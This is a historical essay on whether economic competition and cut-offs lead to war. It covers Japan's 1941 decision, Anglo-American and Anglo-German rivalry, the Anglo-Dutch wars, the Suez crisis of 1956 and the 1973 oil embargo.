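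Benjamin Fordham, in McAllister and colleagues, suggests that the choice was partly fixed before these meetings began. Nationalists had assassinated politicians they thought too conciliatory, and such pressures left in power men who cared enough about Japan's status to risk a war they expected to lose. If so, the discussions would reveal little about domestic politics, because the people who might have disagreed were not present. Russett offers some support, reporting that Tojo feared the army's extremists would revolt over a concession on China, and that he recommended a royal prince as Konoe's successor because only a prince might be able to control them.

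The threat of assassination probably did more to limit the concessions that anyone dared to propose than to fill the government with reckless people eager to fight America. Barnhart describes two army factions, one that wanted an early war with the Soviet Union and one that wanted to build up the economy first. The first murdered the leader of the second, but the second still largely took control of the army by the mid-1930s. In 1941, Konoe resisted war, Nomura advised waiting, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, warned that Japan had little chance of winning.

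### Embargo, expansion and the Soviet Union

Russett argues that Japan would not have attacked if the United States, Britain and the Netherlands had kept selling it raw materials. Japan's war planning supports this. In March 1941 the navy had only a very rough study of a full-scale war with Britain and America, and the government later sent troops into southern Indochina without a definite plan for such a war. By mid-August, about three weeks after the asset freeze, the army and navy had agreed on simultaneous attacks on Malaya and the Philippines.

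But Japan's expansion was the reason for the embargo. The July decision came first, and the officials who made it knew that it might lead to war. The former officers write in one study that the embargo came as a complete surprise, and in the other that officials had put the chance of an economic break as high as 50 percent. The second version seems likelier, given Roosevelt's warning of 24 July. The embargo determined the timing of the conflict, but expansion created it, and Japan would probably have kept buying oil if it had stopped in northern Indochina.

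In his reply to the roundtable's reviewers, Copeland argues instead that the embargo was meant to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Japan would have used any resumed oil supply for that attack, he says, just when Soviet forces were barely holding off Germany, so Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place, knowing that they would draw Japan south. Record also reports evidence that, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Roosevelt hardened his policy to turn Japan away from Siberia. The danger was real, since Japan had 700,000 troops in Manchuria and Hara called the German-Soviet war "the chance of a lifetime".

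Several facts count against this as the main explanation. Japan had already postponed a northern war on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze. Roosevelt thought Britain needed its Asian colonies to keep fighting Germany, and a Japanese attack southward would put those colonies at risk. His service chiefs wanted to avoid a confrontation in the Pacific. China was the main obstacle in the negotiations, and Japan's September position paper covered the Soviet Union only in a note on what to say if asked. Protecting the Soviet Union is a plausible reason why Roosevelt did not restore some sales in August, when he could have, but it does not show that he preferred war with Japan.

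Copeland's argument also weakens the claim that the embargo caused the war. Patrick Shea pointed out that it implies Japan would have fought somebody whether or not it got its oil. Copeland agreed, and said the question was why Japan fought the United States and not the Soviet Union. In that case, Japan's ambition to dominate East Asia made war likely, and the cut-off determined its target.

### What might have prevented it

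Roosevelt's original plan, a partial embargo, would have removed Japan's most urgent deadline. If American sales had covered half of Japan's normal use, its oil stocks would have lasted three to four years instead of 18 to 24 months, into the second half of 1944 at least. Japan's navy would still have been falling behind America's, and Japan might have attacked for that reason. But delay could have changed its leaders' minds, because much of their hope depended on a German victory. On 13 November Nomura advised them to wait a month or two until the course of the world war was clearer, and on 5 December the Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow. Continued sales would have harmed China, where Japan was using the oil to fight.

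A temporary truce was hard to arrange because the two sides disagreed about American aid to Chiang. Record thinks the United States should have accepted a return to the position before July, with Japan out of southern Indochina and trade restored. General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, the American service chiefs, favoured such a deal because it would give them time to strengthen their defences. The two sides could agree on a Japanese withdrawal from southern Indochina in return for oil, but on 24 November Tokyo told Nomura that an end to the aid was indispensable, and Hull had already refused to stop it.

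The remaining option was to let Japan keep part of its position in China. Record believes that American acceptance of Japanese dominance in Manchuria and North China might have avoided the war, and Russett says that in early 1941 Washington would apparently have settled for a halt to the fighting in China. Some evidence suggests the two sides were closer than their formal demands implied. In Plan A, Japan offered to withdraw most of its troops, and Nomura reported Hull as saying on 26 November that he did not insist on immediate withdrawal. But Tojo had insisted at the October meeting that any agreement preserve Japan's gains from the China war, and Chiang's government would have had to accept a settlement against its own interests.

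Neither side had much reason to trust the other's promises. Japan had moved into southern Indochina while negotiating, and the United States could stop the oil again after Japanese troops had left. They might have reduced the risk by exchanging monthly oil shipments for a withdrawal in stages, so that each could stop if the other did. The best time to try this was August or September, when Konoe was still prime minister and wanted to meet Roosevelt. By late November Japan had set a deadline for the talks, and its carriers were at sea.

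## Commercial rivalries that stayed peaceful, and two that ended in war

In the late nineteenth century the United States replaced Britain as the world's largest manufacturer. Nobody cut Britain off from anything it needed, and although an American president hinted at war in 1895, the two governments were on friendly terms ten years later. Over the same years Britain was losing ground to Germany almost as quickly, and in 1914 it went to war with Germany. Because the economic losses were so similar, something else must explain most of the difference in outcome.

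### How far Britain fell behind

The British and American economies were about the same size in 1870, but by 1913 the American one was more than twice as large. The United States had gained over 50 million people, and between 1870 and 1910 its output per head doubled while Britain's rose by about 45%. The shares of world manufacturing and the figures per head below come from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. The figures per head are scaled so that Britain in 1900 equals 100.

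| Country | Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | Share, 1900 | Manufacturing per head, 1880 | Per head, 1900 | Per head, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 18.5% | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| United States | 14.7% | 23.6% | 38 | 69 | 126 |
| Germany | 8.5% | 13.2% | 25 | 52 | 85 |

Britain was still getting richer. Its people made more per head in 1913 than they ever had, and what it lost was rank.

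Britain also lost rank slowly. Its share of combined British and American manufacturing output fell from 61% in 1880 to 44% in 1900, and its share of combined British and German output fell from 73% to 58%. Both declines were less than one percentage point a year. If each side's chance of winning a war had matched these shares, and British leaders had valued next year at 95% of this year, neither decline would have met Fearon's condition for preventive war, even if the war had cost Britain nothing. By this calculation, Britain had no reason to attack either rival just because that rival was growing.

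### The "American invasion"

Around 1900, writers in Britain and the United States described the flood of American exports as a "commercial invasion". Vanderlip (1902), a banker, judged in *The American "Commercial Invasion" of Europe* that England had suffered badly from its war in South Africa but was still the richest country in the world. The newspaper editor W.T. Stead (1901) admitted in *The Americanization of the World* that his title annoyed some British readers, but told them they had no reason to resent the Americans, who were remaking the world largely in Britain's own image.

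The title page of the 1902 edition quotes the free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden, who remarked in 1835 that Britain could prosper only by remodelling its system to match the Americans' better management. Stead was reviving a worry nearly seventy years old, and he also adopted Cobden's remedy of imitating the Americans.

The other proposed remedy was to keep foreign goods out. In May 1903 Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, began campaigning for tariffs that would favour trade within the empire, even at the expense of trade with foreign competitors. Canada had already lowered its duties on British goods, although its imports from the United States had doubled during the 1890s to about $102 million. Chamberlain's campaign split the cabinet and led to his resignation that September, and in 1906 voters elected a government committed to free trade. Britain thus left its market open to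 American and German manufacturers, while both countries went on taxing British goods.

### Venezuela, the canal and Alaska

The quarrels that brought Britain and the United States closest to war had little to do with trade. In July 1895 the American Secretary of State, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain accept arbitration of the border between Venezuela and its colony of British Guiana. Olney described the United States as "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, took until December to reply and scornfully dismissed the demand. On 17 December President Grover Cleveland sent Congress a message that indirectly threatened war.

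According to *Our Brothers Across the Ocean* (Adams, 2002), a thesis on British diplomacy of the period, Salisbury was shaken and accepted arbitration. The danger took a few weeks to pass. On 4 January 1896 The Spectator's *Appearances in America* warned that Cleveland's message had left the president hardly any way to retreat. Arthur Balfour, Salisbury's nephew and later his successor, said in a speech that month that war with the United States carried "the unnatural horror of a civil war". In 1899 the arbitrators awarded most of the disputed land to British Guiana, though the Americans had won the point that Britain must answer to them about territory in the region.

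Britain's next two concessions were larger. An 1850 agreement barred either country from controlling a canal across Central America alone, but in 1901 Britain agreed to let the United States build and run one by itself. In 1903 a tribunal settled the boundary between Alaska and Canada largely in favour of the United States, after the British judge sided with the three Americans against the two Canadians. Canada was indignant, and its government concluded that it could no longer rely on Britain to support Canadian interests against the United States.

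Britain also reduced its forces. Admiral John Fisher withdrew warships from the western Atlantic and from the Pacific coast of Canada. In July 1905 the Canadian government took over Halifax and Esquimalt, the last two fortified ports in Canada that British troops still defended. Officials briefly discussed stationing submarines at Halifax to reassure the Canadians, but dropped the idea after Fisher objected that the Americans would see that the boats could have no purpose except to fight the United States.

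### Why Britain gave way

Canada was almost impossible to defend. Goldwin Smith, a writer who expected Canada to join the United States, pointed out in 1901 that its frontier was about 4,000 miles long and that one hostile gunboat on Lake Superior could cut its main railway in two. Fisher expected Britain to suffer a humiliating defeat there in any war, and said he would not spend "one man or one pound" on preventing it. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere* concludes that Britain had no choice but to yield over the canal and Alaska. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* also attributes the American victories to power and strategic advantage, and adds that they caused little resentment in Britain.

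"No choice" is too strong, at least for 1896, when Britain had much the larger navy. As late as 1904 the army's most senior officer, Lord Roberts, thought that Halifax could hold out against the attacks it would face early in a war. A secret British report of 1903 on how the Americans might invade Canada found that they were quite unprepared to begin. Britain could have done the United States a good deal of damage, but it would probably have lost Canada and had nothing to gain that would have justified this.

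Britain also had more dangerous rivals elsewhere, and many historians emphasise Germany. Rose sums up the standard account, in which the German battle fleet, begun at the end of the 1890s, forced Britain to bring its ships home and look for friends. Mitrovich, in *The Fateful Triangle*, likewise credits Germany's rise with transforming a mostly peaceful rivalry between Britain and the United States. During the Venezuelan crisis, the German emperor publicly congratulated the Boer leader Paul Kruger on defeating a British raid, and according to Historion's *Venezuela*, the British public then insisted on peace with the United States.

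The dates fit this explanation only in part. In December 1900 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, still measured it against the combined fleets of France and Russia and left out Germany. He told Balfour in April 1902, after the canal treaty was signed, that he had only just grasped how much the Germans hated Britain. More generally, Britain had too many possible enemies. In September 1901 Selborne warned the cabinet that Britain could not keep a navy equal to the next two combined if the United States chose to build to its full capacity. Conceding a canal in Central America was much cheaper than competing with the United States in building warships.

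Trade and investment gave both countries a reason to avoid war. Britain bought much of its grain and most of its raw cotton from the United States, and British savers owned a large share of American railway securities. In his book on the subject, summarised on Kris Yotam's wiki page *Great Rapprochement*, Bradford Perkins counts America's place in the British financial system among the causes of the friendship. But these ties were decades old by 1895 and had not stopped the two countries from quarrelling, and Germany was also one of Britain's best customers. Economic ties help explain why neither Britain nor the United States wanted a war, but they are a weaker explanation of why relations improved when they did.

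Kori Schake puts more weight on identity. The Hoover Institution's 2018 notice of her book *Safe Passage* calls the handover from British to American leadership the only peaceful one in history. Schake argues that the two countries came to resemble each other as Britain grew more democratic and the United States acquired an empire, and that each began to treat the other as an exception to its usual rules. Balfour and Chamberlain plainly felt this affinity. In 1898 Chamberlain said that even a terrible war would be worthwhile if it brought about an Anglo-Saxon alliance.

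Lord Lansdowne, the Foreign Secretary from 1900 to 1905 who made the concessions, seems to have felt this kinship much less. Adams found no expressions of racial kinship in his private letters, though he used such language in public when he wanted to calm things down. He gave way on matters he did not consider vital, after judging how strongly the Americans felt about each. Some of the warmth also rested on many Americans' mistaken belief that Britain had protected them from European interference during their war with Spain in 1898. Shared identity probably made the concessions easier to present to Parliament and the public, but Lansdowne would have had good reasons for them without it.

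Britain's position was much less severe than Japan's in 1941 on all four questions. The loss came over decades, and British exporters had other markets in the empire, Asia and Latin America. It weakened Britain's defences only in a region that Britain could safely leave, since 3,000 miles of ocean lay between the American navy and the British coast. British warships could have bombarded American ports but could not have stopped the growth of industry in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Britain could also keep the peace by making small concessions, some of which fell on Canada.

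Britain was not unusual in cutting back its commitments. In *Graceful Decline*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power declined sharply relative to others. They found that these powers often cut back, that this often worked, and that the speed of the decline largely explained how far they did so. If they are right, governments overtaken at an ordinary pace do not usually have to choose between war and ruin.

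### The quarrels of the 1920s

Britain and the United States remained rivals after they became friends. After the First World War Britain owed the United States a large debt, and the Americans had begun a naval programme that Britain could not match. At a conference in Washington in 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to build no battleships for ten years, to cut their fleets to fixed ratios and to leave their Pacific possessions unfortified. Britain had accepted equality with another navy for the first time in generations. Schake (2017), in *A Tale of Two Hegemons*, calls the agreement a triumph for America.

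The agreement did not limit cruisers, the smaller ships that protected trade routes. At Geneva in 1927 the British said they needed about seventy because their empire was so spread out. The Americans wanted fewer, larger ships and insisted on equality at a lower total. The talks failed amid much bad feeling. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, told the cabinet that war with the United States was not unthinkable, although ministers said in public that it was. In 1930 a new British government settled for fifty.

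The quarrel over rubber was closer to a cut-off of supply. The United States used most of the world's rubber for car tyres, and British colonies grew most of it. In 1922 Britain began restricting exports from Malaya and Ceylon to rescue planters from very low prices and to earn dollars. The price rose from under 20 cents a pound to over a dollar in 1925. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, campaigned against the scheme and urged Americans to use less rubber. The tyre maker Harvey Firestone leased land in Liberia and Henry Ford bought some in Brazil, but Dutch growers in the East Indies, who had stayed outside the scheme, did more to break it by taking a growing share of the market. Britain abandoned the scheme in 1928.

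Britain was deliberately restricting the supply of rubber, which American industry could not do without, and nobody in Washington seriously proposed going to war over it. Rubber was expensive but still on sale. The Dutch were already selling more, though new plantations would take years to produce. Britain wanted money from its customers and was not seeking to change American policy. The American navy had enough fuel and tyres throughout.

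### Japan in the 1980s

By the 1980s the United States feared that Japan would overtake it. In a 1989 Harris poll for *Business Week*, about two-thirds of Americans said Japan's economy was a more serious threat than the Soviet armed forces, and about a fifth said the reverse. The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the United States, but the Cold War was winding down and many people no longer expected it to use them.

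Semiconductors alarmed officials the most. American firms accused Japanese firms of keeping foreign chips out of Japan and of selling memory chips abroad below cost to drive American firms out of business. In 1986 the two governments agreed on minimum prices and a larger foreign share of the Japanese market. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods.

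The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* explains why the dispute went no further. Japan was a treaty ally whose military ambitions did not match its economic ones, and American defence officials expected nothing worse than depending on foreign suppliers for essential parts. In this account, American innovation did more than the trade agreements to restore the balance, and Japan's financial bubble burst soon afterwards.

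George Friedman and Meredith LeBard did predict a war, in *The Coming War with Japan* (1991). They argued that the end of the Cold War would remove the reason for the US-Japanese alliance. Japan still imported nearly all its oil and raw materials along sea routes that the American navy controlled. They thought the United States would be tempted to use that control to win trade disputes, and Japan would build a navy to escape it. The public was worried about Japanese cars and chips, but the war in the book comes from a threat to Japan's supplies, much as in 1941.

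Japanese writers had a similar worry from the other side. Young and Levy (2010) report in *Domestic politics and the escalation of commercial rivalry* that several compared Japan with the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic, a rich trading nation that a stronger neighbour had bullied. One subtitled a book *We Can See Japan in Dutch History*.

The case supports the view that leaders tolerate commercial rivals, but it is an easy test. American troops were stationed in Japan, so its growth did not endanger the United States. Japan's economy stopped gaining on the American one in the early 1990s, while still well behind, so it is unknown how Americans would have reacted to being overtaken.

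### Britain and Germany before 1914

British complaints about German competition were at least as loud as those about American goods. From 1887 a British law required foreign goods to be marked with their origin, and a popular 1896 book warning of German competition was titled *Made in Germany*. The complaints had some basis, as Germany mined 41% as much coal as Britain in the early 1880s and 68% as much twenty years later, according to Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook*. By 1913 Germany had 17.7% of the world's industrial production and Britain had 14.0%. Young and Levy, following the historian Paul Kennedy, consider economic competition a critical part of the rivalry that contributed to the First World War.

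The trade disputes themselves stayed small. When Canada lowered its duties on British goods in 1897, Britain ended an old treaty that had entitled German goods to the same treatment in the colonies. Germany retaliated against Canada, and in 1903 it threatened to retaliate against Britain too if other colonies followed Canada. Canada raised its duties on German goods. Lansdowne called the affair "clumsy and absurd" and wrote that Britain did not mean to rush into a tariff war. German exporters could still sell most goods in Britain duty-free.

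British business people were not pressing for war. Many bankers and merchants had close links with Germany and wanted good relations, and in the last days of July 1914 the City of London strongly favoured staying out. The cabinet chose war because Germany had invaded Belgium and might defeat France and dominate the continent. Broadberry and Burhop (2007) note that worry about German competition returned between the wars, when Germany won back its export markets.

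Trade rivalry therefore mattered much less than the navy and the balance of power in Europe. But German industry paid for the German fleet and army, so displacement contributed indirectly. American industry was also paying for a new fleet, which had worried Selborne too. Britain let that fleet grow because it was an ocean away, while the German one was being built a day's sailing from the English coast. A navy that could beat the British in the North Sea could have landed an army or starved the country, which imported most of its wheat. German trade alone never posed that threat of strangulation.

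Selborne's questions of April 1902 show how British ministers approached the matter. He asked the ambassador in Berlin, through Lansdowne, what the German government and people would do if Britain were at war with France and Russia, and how Germany would use its ships. He did not ask about markets. The ambassador thought, too confidently as it turned out, that the Germans understood their own interests, because they would be at the mercy of France and Russia if Britain ceased to be a great power.

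In Germany, the fear of economic exclusion may have mattered more. Copeland argues that German leaders expected other powers to shut them out, and Chamberlain's tariff campaign gave them some reason to. But British voters had rejected his tariffs in 1906 and again in 1910, so in 1914 exclusion from the British market was still only possible.

### England and the Dutch Republic

The First Anglo-Dutch War, from 1652 to 1654, is the best candidate for a war caused by trade. Israel, in *Competing Cousins*, counts the three wars the two countries fought between 1652 and 1674 among the very few major conflicts in British history caused mainly by commercial rivalry. Others disagree, including the Dutch historian Groenveld (2024), who thinks in *Seventeenth-Century Anglo-Dutch Wars* that neither "trade war" nor "political war" describes the first of them. He gives the most detailed account of the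 years before it.

England had profited from embargoes against the Dutch. While the Dutch were fighting Spain, from 1621 until the late 1640s, Spain and Portugal closed their ports to Dutch ships. English merchants took over much of the business and drove the Dutch out of the Mediterranean. Peace with Spain in 1648 reversed this almost at once. Dutch freight and insurance charges fell, and Dutch merchants could soon borrow at about half the interest rate that English merchants paid. Dutch competition and the civil war between king and Parliament together put English trade into crisis.

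Meanwhile, Parliament tried to cut off the royalists' supplies by banning trade with royalist ports in England and Ireland, then with Scotland, and in 1650 with the American colonies that supported the king. Many Dutch captains ignored the bans, and Parliament's warships and privateers seized 12 Dutch ships in 1648, 22 in 1649, 50 in 1650, 126 in 1651 and 106 in the first half of 1652. A fully laden ship was valued in London at about £15,000 on average, so the ships taken in 1651 could have been worth up to £1.9 million, although the English released some of them. The royalists also took Dutch ships, but only 14 in 1651.

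In March 1651 Parliament sent envoys to The Hague to propose a close union of the two Protestant republics. The Dutch wanted to talk about trade, and the envoys went home in July without an agreement. In October Parliament passed the Navigation Act. According to EBSCO's *Navigation Act and the Anglo-Dutch Wars*, goods could enter England only in English ships or in ships of the country that produced them, and foreigners could not fish in English waters. The Dutch lived largely by carrying other countries' goods, so the law targeted their main business.

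Historians dispute who wanted the law. Groenveld attributes it to a group of newer London merchants and their friends in Parliament. Borus (2024), in *The political and ideological causes of the Anglo-Dutch wars*, says it was the work of Puritan politicians who wanted to punish the Dutch for refusing the union. Both accounts may be partly true, since merchants could have drafted a law that others voted for out of anger. The English barely enforced it in the first half of 1652, because a Dutch embassy was in London trying to have it withdrawn. The seizures continued throughout the talks and probably did more harm than the law.

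That spring the Dutch sent out a large fleet, which they said was purely to defend free shipping. England claimed sovereignty over the surrounding seas and expected foreign ships to lower their flags. When the fleet met an English squadron off Dover in May, the Dutch admiral did not lower his, and the two sides fought for several hours. Parliament broke off the talks and refused to consider further Dutch concessions. This is the kind of spiral Copeland describes, in which one country's attempt to protect its trade looks to another like preparation for an attack.

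Jack Levy and Salvatore Ali studied the path to this war in *From Commercial Competition to Strategic Rivalry to War* (1998). By Young and Levy's summary, they found that competition for trade led to war only after it had become a contest for naval power. The trade dispute involved control of the Channel for the English and, for the Dutch, fisheries that their economy depended on so heavily that losing them was a matter of survival. England was also catching up at sea, and *Competing navies* treats the three wars as stages in an arms race that left both countries with permanent navies.

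The peace terms are evidence against a purely commercial explanation of the war. England won most of the battles in home waters, yet Oliver Cromwell, by then its ruler, demanded few trading advantages in 1654. He cared more about keeping the House of Orange, the princely family related to the Stuart kings, out of power in the Dutch Republic. English merchants would probably have gained more if the war had been fought mainly for them.

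The later Anglo-Dutch wars also had causes other than trade. Historians have called the war of 1665 to 1667 the clearest case of a purely commercial war in English history, and a parliamentary committee did collect merchants' complaints in 1664 to provoke a war. But a court faction around the king's brother also wanted it, and Borus adds that many royalists hated the Dutch as republicans. The war went badly for England, which made economic concessions at the end. The third war followed from England's secret treaty with France. The Dutch still led the world in trade after all three wars.

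### From outselling to excluding

Governments often exclude foreign competitors without a war. The United States taxed British manufactures heavily throughout the rapprochement, Britain restricted rubber exports in the 1920s, and Reagan put duties on Japanese electronics. In all these cases the losers could still sell or buy elsewhere, and none of the governments used force to make the restriction work. A tariff operates inside the country that imposes it, whereas the English Parliament's bans and seizures reached Dutch ships at sea, on their way between other countries, and the Dutch could not keep trading without protecting those ships with warships.

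The War of Jenkins' Ear, between Britain and Spain from 1739, began in much the same way. Spain reserved trade with its American colonies for itself, British merchants smuggled, and Spanish coastguards seized their ships, including some that were trading legally. A first crisis over these seizures in 1731 passed without war. In January 1739 Spain agreed to pay £95,000 in compensation, but a British company refused to pay the £68,000 it owed the Spanish king, and the settlement collapsed.

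Young and Levy conclude that the trade dispute was necessary for this war but not sufficient. Robert Walpole, the prime minister, wanted peace, and the balance of power in Europe favoured it. His opponents in Parliament used the merchants' grievances and public anger to force him into war. The dispute with the Dutch had led to war through strategic rivalry, but there was no serious strategic rivalry with Spain. A quarrel over seized ships can therefore also lead to war through domestic politics.

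In 1651 the Dutch were outselling England, and England turned to trade exclusion. The Dutch, who stood to lose most from a cut-off, sent embassies, kept their merchant ships in port for a time and offered concessions until the end. In Monteiro and Debs's model, a dependent country may attack because it cannot trust a stronger one. In this case England, the stronger country, pressed the Dutch until a clash occurred, because it thought it could win by force what it was losing in the market.

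In 1652 England had some reason to think it could take Dutch wealth by force. Much of that wealth consisted of ships and cargoes that had to pass the English coast, and England enlarged its merchant fleet considerably by capturing hundreds of Dutch ships. In 1900 Britain was again the strongest naval power and was again losing markets, this time to the United States, but American wealth lay in mines, farms and factories far inland. The British navy could have stopped American exports for a while, but that would also have cut off much of Britain's own supply of grain and cotton.

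## Economic cut-offs since 1945, from Suez to AI chips

Since 1945 governments have often cut other countries off from money, oil, trade and technology, but the targets have rarely gone to war over it, as Japan did in 1941. One reason is that a country that can strangle another can usually defeat it too. This can't be the only reason, since Japan attacked a much stronger country. A target's response also depends on what the other side demands and whether fighting would bring back what the target has lost.

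### Suez, 1956

The Suez war began with a fear of economic strangulation. On 26 July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, through which much of western Europe's oil travelled. Ships kept passing, but the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, would not leave President Gamal Abdel Nasser in control of the route. Britain, France and Israel planned a joint attack. Israel invaded Sinai on 29 October, and the other two joined in two days later. Egypt then blocked the canal, and saboteurs in Syria wrecked a pipeline that carried oil to the Mediterranean, so the attack brought about the cut-off that Britain and France had feared.

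Britain's more urgent problem was money. The pound was fixed at $2.80, and the Bank of England kept it there by buying pounds with its dollars. The Bank tried to hold at least $2 billion in reserve because it thought markets would take a lower figure as a sign that devaluation was near. Britain earned more abroad than it spent throughout 1956 and 1957, as Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* But anyone who held pounds had a reason to sell before everybody else did, and after the invasion the selling became a run.

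Harold Macmillan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had returned from Washington in September confident of American help. George Humphrey, the US Treasury Secretary, now told him that Britain could have it once it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations", which had called for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, and Macmillan thought that would be enough, but the United States also wanted the troops out. On 4 December Macmillan would have to announce that the reserves had fallen below the floor.

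The cabinet set 22 December as its deadline for withdrawal, and Britain promised on 3 December to withdraw. Macmillan's representatives met Humphrey the same day. He first objected to a large loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), then abruptly proposed that Britain draw $561 million at once and have another $739 million on call. The total equalled Britain's entire IMF quota, and the run on the pound stopped.

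Washington held back help with oil in the same way. American companies could have organised emergency supplies for Europe through a joint committee, but on 4 November senior officials agreed to take no initiative, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956* (1956). They were aware of the danger, and Europe's oil supply was the first item on the agenda four days later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). On 30 November the companies got permission to act. A State Department telegram asked the embassy in London to tell the British Foreign Secretary that morning, since the news might help him in talks with his French counterpart.

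Nobody in London considered fighting the United States. Britain had no other source of dollars on that scale, and the pressure worked within about five weeks. But a war could not have produced dollars, and Britain relied on American forces for protection against the Soviet Union. The American demand was also easy to meet. Britain had to leave a strip of Egypt it had held for a month, whereas Japan was told in 1941 to leave China after four years of war. Suez humiliated Britain and helped end Eden's career, but British politicians who favoured withdrawal did not face assassination, as some in Japan had.

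Boughton was the IMF's historian and writes mainly about the financial side of the Suez crisis. American and world opinion also pushed Britain towards peace. The financial pressure explains Britain's December withdrawal better than the November ceasefire.

Of the wars since 1945, Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 probably comes closest to the Japanese case. Two weeks earlier Nasser had closed the Straits of Tiran, the route to Israel's southern port of Eilat, where most of its oil arrived. Israel had warned for ten years that it would treat a closure as an act of war. Unlike Britain in 1956, it could use force to get back what it had lost, because its army could reach the strait. The closure was only part of the reason for the war. Nasser had also moved a large army into Sinai and expelled the United Nations peacekeepers, and Israeli commanders were at least as worried about a military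 attack as about the closure.

### The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74

In October 1973 the United States flew weapons to Israel during its war with Egypt and Syria. On 17 October the Arab oil producers agreed to cut their output by 5% a month. Three days later, after President Richard Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, Saudi Arabia stopped all oil shipments to the United States. It soon extended the ban to fuel for American forces.

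The ban on military fuel was serious. *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*, an official U.S. Department of Defense history, reports that in 1970 the Gulf countries supplied 89% of the oil American forces used in South-East Asia. Oil prices quadrupled, and the chairman of Exxon warned officials that the American economy might break down.

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted a plan to seize oilfields. He favoured landing marines in Abu Dhabi, a small emirate with few central institutions, and put the chance of using such a plan at perhaps 10% if diplomacy failed. When Henry Kissinger heard on 27 October that Schlesinger had talked of sending troops, he said "He is insane", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. By early November Kissinger was himself asking for a plan for "grabbing some Middle East oil".

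The planning did not get far. America's permanent force in the Gulf was a command ship and two destroyers, and sending a single aircraft carrier towards the Arabian Sea stretched the navy's logistics to the limit. American forces lacked the supplies and bases to hold an oilfield and keep it pumping. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called Abu Dhabi the "least unattractive" option, and he and other officers worried about the consequences of an attack. In January 1974 Kissinger asked whether there was a contingency plan, and Schlesinger said there was "a piss-poor one".

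America's allies seem to have taken the talk more seriously than the plan deserved. Schlesinger told the British ambassador, Lord Cromer, that it was no longer obvious to him that the United States could not use force. He also asked why Britain had not finished the job at Suez, though Washington had stopped it. Cromer found the conversation worrying. In December a British intelligence committee judged that seizing oil-producing areas was the option "uppermost in American thinking". *Did Nixon Plot Mideast Invasion?*, from CBS News, reported this judgment after the government released the committee's paper thirty years later.

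The Arab oil embargo ended in March 1974, after five months. Saudi Arabia's foreign minister had told the American ambassador in November that the producers could lift it once there was real movement towards peace. Kissinger then negotiated an agreement to separate the Israeli and Egyptian armies, and one between Israel and Syria was expected. Washington wanted these agreements anyway, so it gave up little by meeting the producers' main condition.

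The threat of force may also have helped end the embargo. An American government study later argued that, with warships nearby, the Arab states could not rule out an attack. But the Saudi foreign minister complained that Kissinger's public hint of countermeasures made the embargo harder to lift, because Israel's supporters would claim a victory. Diplomacy probably mattered more, because the diplomatic progress was recent when the embargo ended, while the warships had been in the region for months.

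The embargo was also much milder than a complete cut-off. Only part of America's imported oil came from Arab countries, and oil companies diverted supplies from elsewhere to American ports. Americans queued for petrol and paid far more for it, but their factories and armed forces kept working.

### Kissinger's threshold

Ten months after the embargo ended, Kissinger publicly distinguished between a price dispute and strangulation. JTA's *Kissinger Does Not Rule out Military Action* (1975) quotes the same words as the official transcript, along with two qualifications. He would consider force "only in the gravest emergency", and he thought a president would be reckless to act without considering what the Soviet Union might do.

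Two weeks later, on Bill Moyers's television programme, he narrowed the case further. In the Department of State's transcript, he describes a hypothetical situation in which the producers start a confrontation and try to strangle the whole industrialised world. He ruled out using force to settle oil prices. Under his threshold, therefore, the cut-off had to be severe and threaten America's allies as well, and the other side had to move first. The 1973 embargo was not severe enough, and the producers would have denied that they moved first, since they were responding to American arms for Israel.

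Kissinger told Moyers that seizing oilfields was neither America's intention nor its policy. Five months earlier, in August 1974, Schlesinger had suggested that a future crisis might force the United States to seize Abu Dhabi, and Kissinger had agreed that it should plan for this. He had also wondered whether the military had plans for Saudi Arabia. His denial was accurate, because a contingency plan is not a policy, but the threshold for using force that he stated publicly may have been higher than the one he would have applied in a crisis. He had reason to reassure the producers. When Schlesinger mentioned military measures on television in May 1975, Prince Fahd of Saudi Arabia promptly postponed a visit to Washington.

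JTA's *Simon May Be Writing Scenario for Kissinger's View on Force* reports a memorandum of 14 January 1975 in which the Treasury Secretary, William Simon, wrote that a sudden loss of more than a million barrels of oil a day would "clearly threaten to impair our national security". Simon was making a legal case for importing less oil, and probably not setting a numerical threshold for war. His words echo a 1962 trade law that lets a president restrict imports on security grounds, and Ford used his finding that month to raise fees on imported oil.

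### Do sanctions lead to fighting?

Statistical studies associate sanctions with more fighting, which seems at first to contradict these cases. *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (Lektzian and Sprecher 2007) found that the use of military force became significantly more likely after a country imposed sanctions. The paper treats sanctions as a signal of resolve that is convincing only if they also hurt the sender. Democratic leaders have trouble sending that signal because they prefer sanctions that don't hurt their own voters, so the target may not believe they are serious. But they have also committed themselves in public, and the same voters may punish them for backing down. Democracies were therefore especially likely to end up in an armed dispute after imposing sanctions.

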